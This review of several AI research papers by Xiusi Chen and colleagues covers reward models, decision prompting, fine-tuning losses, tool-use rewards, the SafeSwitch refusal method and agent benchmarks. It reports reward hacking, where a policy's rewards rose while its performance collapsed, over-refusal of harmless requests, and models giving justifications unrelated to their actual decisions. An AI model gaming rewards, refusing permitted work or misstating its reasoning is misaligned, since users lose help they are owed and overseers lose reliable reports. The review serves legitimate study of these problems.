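Comparing pairs adds computation, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer. When Guo and colleagues used their model in reinforcement learning, they had a language model write eight answers to each prompt, matched each answer with four random opponents and turned the results into ratings like those used in chess. That takes 32 reasoned judgments per prompt, where a scoring model would need eight quick passes. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) addresses the added computation by combining quick scores and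 slow reasoning in a single model, and warns that long reasoning can also lead to overthinking.

A bigger gap is that Chen and colleagues did not train a language model on RM-R1's judgments. Results for a similar reward model by Guo and colleagues are mixed. When they used its verdicts as preference labels to train a 7B Qwen model, the Qwen model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 18.3 to 55.4, compared with 51.9 using labels from GPT-4o. But when Lai and colleagues used the same 32B reward model for reinforcement learning, the language model's rewards kept rising while its performance collapsed. Performance kept improving when Qwen3-14B was the judge, even though the two judges had almost the same benchmark accuracy. RM-R1's benchmark scores therefore cannot show whether it would be safe to train a language model on its judgments.

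In their ethics statement, Chen and colleagues write that the study "poses no foreseeable ethical risks" and that the method raises no concerns about bias or security. That is hard to accept, because models trained on a reward model take on its preferences. The team had noticed that Claude paid attention to safety while o3 tended to put helpfulness first, and they used both as teachers. As with IterAlign, the choice of stronger model partly determines which values the trained model learns.

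## Other work at UIUC: decisions, tool use and training objectives

Chen is a joint first author of two other papers from UIUC, one on decision-making and one on fine-tuning. He is a middle author of the rest of the papers described here.

### DecisionFlow: choosing by an explicit score

In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models often give a decision and then make up a justification that had little to do with it. They have the model make its decision by adding up weighted scores for each criterion. RM-R1 also gives each criterion in its rubric a weight, but it never adds up the results.

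The method uses only prompts, with no training. In the paper's main example, a paramedic at the scene of a bombing can save one of two people. A young woman has severe fractures and may bleed to death even with treatment. The likely bomber has minor injuries but has stopped breathing, and treatment would probably save him. The model has to decide on utilitarian grounds, which here means saving as many lives as possible. It goes through four steps:

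1. It lists the possible actions and the attributes that matter, here the urgency of each patient's condition and the chance of survival.
2. It weights each attribute from 0 to 1 by its relevance to the goal, and drops any below a cutoff of 0.3.
3. It scores each action $a$ on each attribute $j$ and combines the scores $r_{a,j}$ and weights $w_{a,j}$ into a utility function, $U(a) = \sum_j w_{a,j}\, r_{a,j}$. It also notes any constraints, here that the paramedic can treat only one patient.
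4. It picks the action with the highest total and explains the choice.

The woman scores 0.6 for urgency and 0.1 for survival, and the bomber scores 0.9 for both. With the model's weights, the totals are $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.85 \times 0.1 = 0.625$ for her and $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.62$ for him, so the model selects the bomber for treatment.

An ordinary step-by-step prompt led to the same choice, partly on the grounds that the bomber might give the police useful information. DecisionFlow's advantage here is that a reader can see which numbers determined the decision. But those numbers are the model's guesses, and the model can misread them. In one published error, it calculated 1.26 for one strategy and 1.17 for another, then chose the second.

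The team used two benchmarks. Medical Triage Alignment has 200 scenarios, which the team developed from 62 earlier ones with GPT-4o's help and checked by hand. In each scenario, the model must show a high or low degree of an attribute such as fairness or risk aversion. In DeLLMa, the model must choose the most profitable fruit to grow or stock to buy, with 120 questions of each kind.

The reported gain of up to 30% is GPT-4o's improvement on DeLLMa, from 40.4% with step-by-step prompting to 70.7%. That baseline is weak, since random guessing would get about 30%, and on the stock questions GPT-4o did worse than that with every ordinary prompt. The older GPT-4 scored 65.8% with a method designed for DeLLMa, and DecisionFlow beat that by only 4.2 points. The stock questions are the 120 possible combinations of two or more from the same seven stocks. A method that identifies the best of the seven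 gets at least 63 of them right, so the test provides much less evidence than 120 independent questions would.

On triage, GPT-4o averaged 79.3% with DecisionFlow, compared with 69.3% with the best ordinary prompt. The result depends heavily on the cutoff in step 2. The team tried five values on the same scenarios and reported the best. With a cutoff of 0.1 or 0.5, DecisionFlow averaged about 60%, well below the ordinary prompt.

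Most of the triage gain came from instructions to show a low degree of an attribute, such as fairness. Accuracy on these instructions rose from 49.5% to 68.0%. A low-fairness instruction allows the model to favor patients with high social status or from its own unit, so alignment in this benchmark means following whatever values the user sets, including ones many people would reject.

The military setting reflects the paper's funding from DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) program, which studies when people would trust an algorithm with hard decisions such as battlefield triage. Chen gave his DARPA talk at a meeting of this program, and his paper on training objectives acknowledges support from the same contract.

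### Which objective suits fine-tuning

The usual fine-tuning loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examine when this loss is the right choice. Chen is the third of five authors and shares equal credit with Gaotang Li and Ruizhong Qiu. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

The standard loss pushes hardest on the tokens that the model found least likely. That makes sense for a model that knows nothing yet. But a pre-trained model already knows a lot, and an unlikely token in a long reasoning trace may be a mistake or just an odd choice of words. The team therefore studied a family of alternatives,

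$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0 this becomes $-\log p$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is $1 - p$. The strength of the push towards a token is $p^\alpha(1-p)$. For a token at 1% probability, that is 0.99 under the standard loss but 0.0099 under $1-p$, a hundred times weaker. For a token at 50%, the push is only halved.

Which loss worked better depended on how much the model already knew about the domain. The team estimated this from the average probability that models gave the training tokens before fine-tuning. These are typical results, with scores in percent:

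| Domain | Average probability | Model | Score with $-\log p$ | Score with $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | about 0.50 | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Letter puzzles | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5 7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

In math, where the models were strong, the standard loss barely improved on the untrained model's 20.2%. Keeping that loss but skipping every token with a probability below 20% raised the score to 38.2%, which suggests that training on the unlikely tokens had held the score down. In medicine, the choice of loss made little difference. The puzzles, which use text characters to draw large letters, were almost entirely new to the models, and $1-p$ gave the right answers too little weight for the models to learn them.

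Math and letter puzzles differ in many ways besides how well a model knows them, so the team got better evidence that the model's ability matters by keeping the training data fixed and varying the model's size. On general instructions, the standard loss worked better for a 3-billion-parameter model, but $1-p$ improved relative to it as the size rose to 14 billion.

Other researchers had already proposed a loss essentially the same as $1-p$, so the paper's main contribution is showing where it fails. Developers can check the average probability before choosing a loss, but a model that is confidently wrong will look strong by this measure, and the $1-p$ loss would do little to correct it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that probability is an imperfect guide to ability, and leave to future work a loss that adapts during training.

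### ToolRL: partial credit for using tools

Chen is the fifth of eight authors on *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that year. *ToolRL* compares ways to reward a model for calling external tools, such as a search engine. A call consists of the tool's name and a value for each of its parameters.

The reward consists of 1 point for the correct format and between −3 and 3 points for the correctness of the model's calls, with partial credit for tool names, parameter names and parameter values. Suppose the right call is to a weather tool, with Urbana as the city and Friday as the day. The tool's name, the set of parameter names and each of the two values are worth one match point apiece. A model that gets only the day wrong earns three of the four match points, which the formula converts to $6 \times \frac{3}{4} - 3 = 1.5$.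 An all-or-nothing reward would give it −3, the same as for choosing the wrong tool.

The team trained models on 4,000 examples with GRPO, the algorithm used for RM-R1. They then compared reward designs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a broad test of tool use (overall accuracy in percent):

| Reward design | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL's partial credit | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
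| All or nothing for correctness | 36.7 | 51.4 | 36.0 |
| Equal maximum for format and correctness | 39.5 | 51.8 | 42.5 |
| Gradual shift from format to correctness | 45.7 | 53.8 | 46.9 |
| Partial credit plus a bonus for longer reasoning | 33.2 | 48.9 | 45.0 |

Partial credit worked better than the all-or-nothing reward for every model, though only slightly for the 3B Qwen model. The smallest model scored lower mainly because it stopped recognizing when no tool was suitable. It handled 56% of such cases correctly with partial credit, 12% with the all-or-nothing reward and 5% with the bonus for length. RM-R1 had become more accurate when allowed to reason for longer, but its team raised a limit and did not reward the model for using more words.

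Reinforcement learning also clearly outperformed supervised fine-tuning for the Qwen models. The 7B version scored 42.0% before training, 36.5% after fine-tuning on the same examples and 58.4% with ToolRL. But the two methods tied at about 44% for Llama, so the paper's subtitle, *Reward is All Tool Learning Needs*, is too strong. ToolRL also needs a known correct call for every step, which developers often lack for open-ended tasks.

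Later researchers have not settled on partial credit. *MATCH* (2026), another paper on training models to use tools, contrasts ToolRL with Tool-N1, which uses an all-or-nothing reward, and Tool-Zero, which varies the strictness of its scoring during training.

### SafeSwitch: refusing only when necessary

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. SafeSwitch tries to avoid this by making the model more cautious only when it is about to give a harmful answer. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the SafeSwitch paper, explains how the method works.

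As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called its internal state. SafeSwitch adds two small networks that take these numbers as input. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other the probability that the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies the two probabilities, and if the result is above 50%, it turns on a refusal head, an adjustment to the model's last layer that makes the model refuse and explain why. If a request is 90% likely to be harmful and the model is 80% likely to comply, the result is 72%, so the refusal head turns on. If the model is only 10% likely to comply with the same request, the result is 9% and the refusal head stays off.

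The team tested four open models. SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, so lower is better. The third test measures how often it answers harmless requests that look suspicious, and AlpacaEval how often GPT-4 prefers its answers to a reference answer. The table shows the scores before and after adding SafeSwitch, in percent:

| Model | SORRY-Bench | TrustLLM | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
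|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 → 6.6 | 19.2 → 7.6 | 73.5 → 62.5 | 32.6 → 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6 → 11.1 | 28.1 → 9.0 | 70.5 → 61.5 | 37.9 → 34.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 71.8 → 9.0 | 36.8 → 9.5 | 74.0 → 54.0 | 28.6 → 27.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 80.9 → 7.6 | 37.1 → 12.6 | 79.0 → 55.5 | 37.7 → 32.2 |

The reported cut of about 80% in harmful outputs is roughly the average over both safety tests. It was 85% to 91% on SORRY-Bench and 61% to 74% on TrustLLM. The models stayed almost as useful on ordinary requests, and their scores on trivia questions hardly changed. But they answered 9 to 24 percentage points fewer of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, so SafeSwitch reduces excessive refusal without eliminating it. Leaving the refusal head on all the time was much worse, with Ministral answering only 2% of these requests.

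Training the refusal head on requests from the same two benchmarks also improved the safety figures. When the team trained Llama's refusal head on only one benchmark and tested it on the other, harmful answers fell by about half, which is probably a better guide to how SafeSwitch would handle new kinds of harmful requests.

### Recent work on agents

RM-R1 could earn its full reward for a right verdict with bad reasons. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025), on which Chen is third of six authors, makes this harder by tying the reward for a right verdict to the evidence cited. It trains a model to check claims with up to three searches, decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and cite that evidence. When a claim is supported or refuted, the right label earns 2 points if the model cites all the evidence in the answer key, 1 point if it cites more than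 half, and nothing otherwise. The model can also earn up to 1 point for precise citations and 1 for format.

The main measure was how often the model got both the label and the evidence right. On FEVER, a standard set of claims to check, a 3B Qwen model improved from 19.0% to 49.1%, ahead of GPT-4o's 41.1%. It gained between 7 and 16 points on four other datasets. Most of the improvement on FEVER was in citing evidence, since accuracy on the label alone rose only from 62.8% to 69.6%. Scientific claims remained hard, and the model got both parts right for only 11% of supported claims and 15% of refuted ones. It searched a fixed collection of texts, which is easier than checking claims against the changing web. The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026.

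*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant to learn which meetings a user would keep when several overlap. Chen is fourth of seven authors. The test has ten fictional users, each with 104 conflicts over a year. After each decision, the assistant is told whether it chose the right meeting. With five meetings per conflict, GPT-5 was wrong 35% of the time and improved little over the year. PEARL adds a written memory of the user's apparent priorities and uses reinforcement learning to reward good decisions, rankings of the meetings and use of the memory. The team reports an error rate 55% lower than the strongest baseline's, which would be about 16% if that baseline was wrong 35% of the time. PEARL's error rate also fell by 76% between the first and last quarters of the year. However, the same software generated the training and test calendars, and each user's priorities were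 fixed, so real users could be much harder to learn from.

Two other papers from 2026 show how agents can fail at planning. In a study at ACL 2026, on which Chen is fourth of eleven authors, agents could use simulators to predict the results of their actions, but some did so less than 1% of the time. Access to a simulator sometimes reduced performance by up to 5%.

The newest paper on Xiusi Chen's ACL Anthology page is PlanBench-XL (EMNLP 2026), which lists Chen tenth of twelve authors. PlanBench-XL tests agents on 327 retail tasks with 1,665 tools, which the agents have to search for as they work. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of the tasks under normal conditions, but 11.4% when the researchers made the most severe changes to the tools, such as removing them or making them fail. Agents had particular trouble when a tool failed without an error message.
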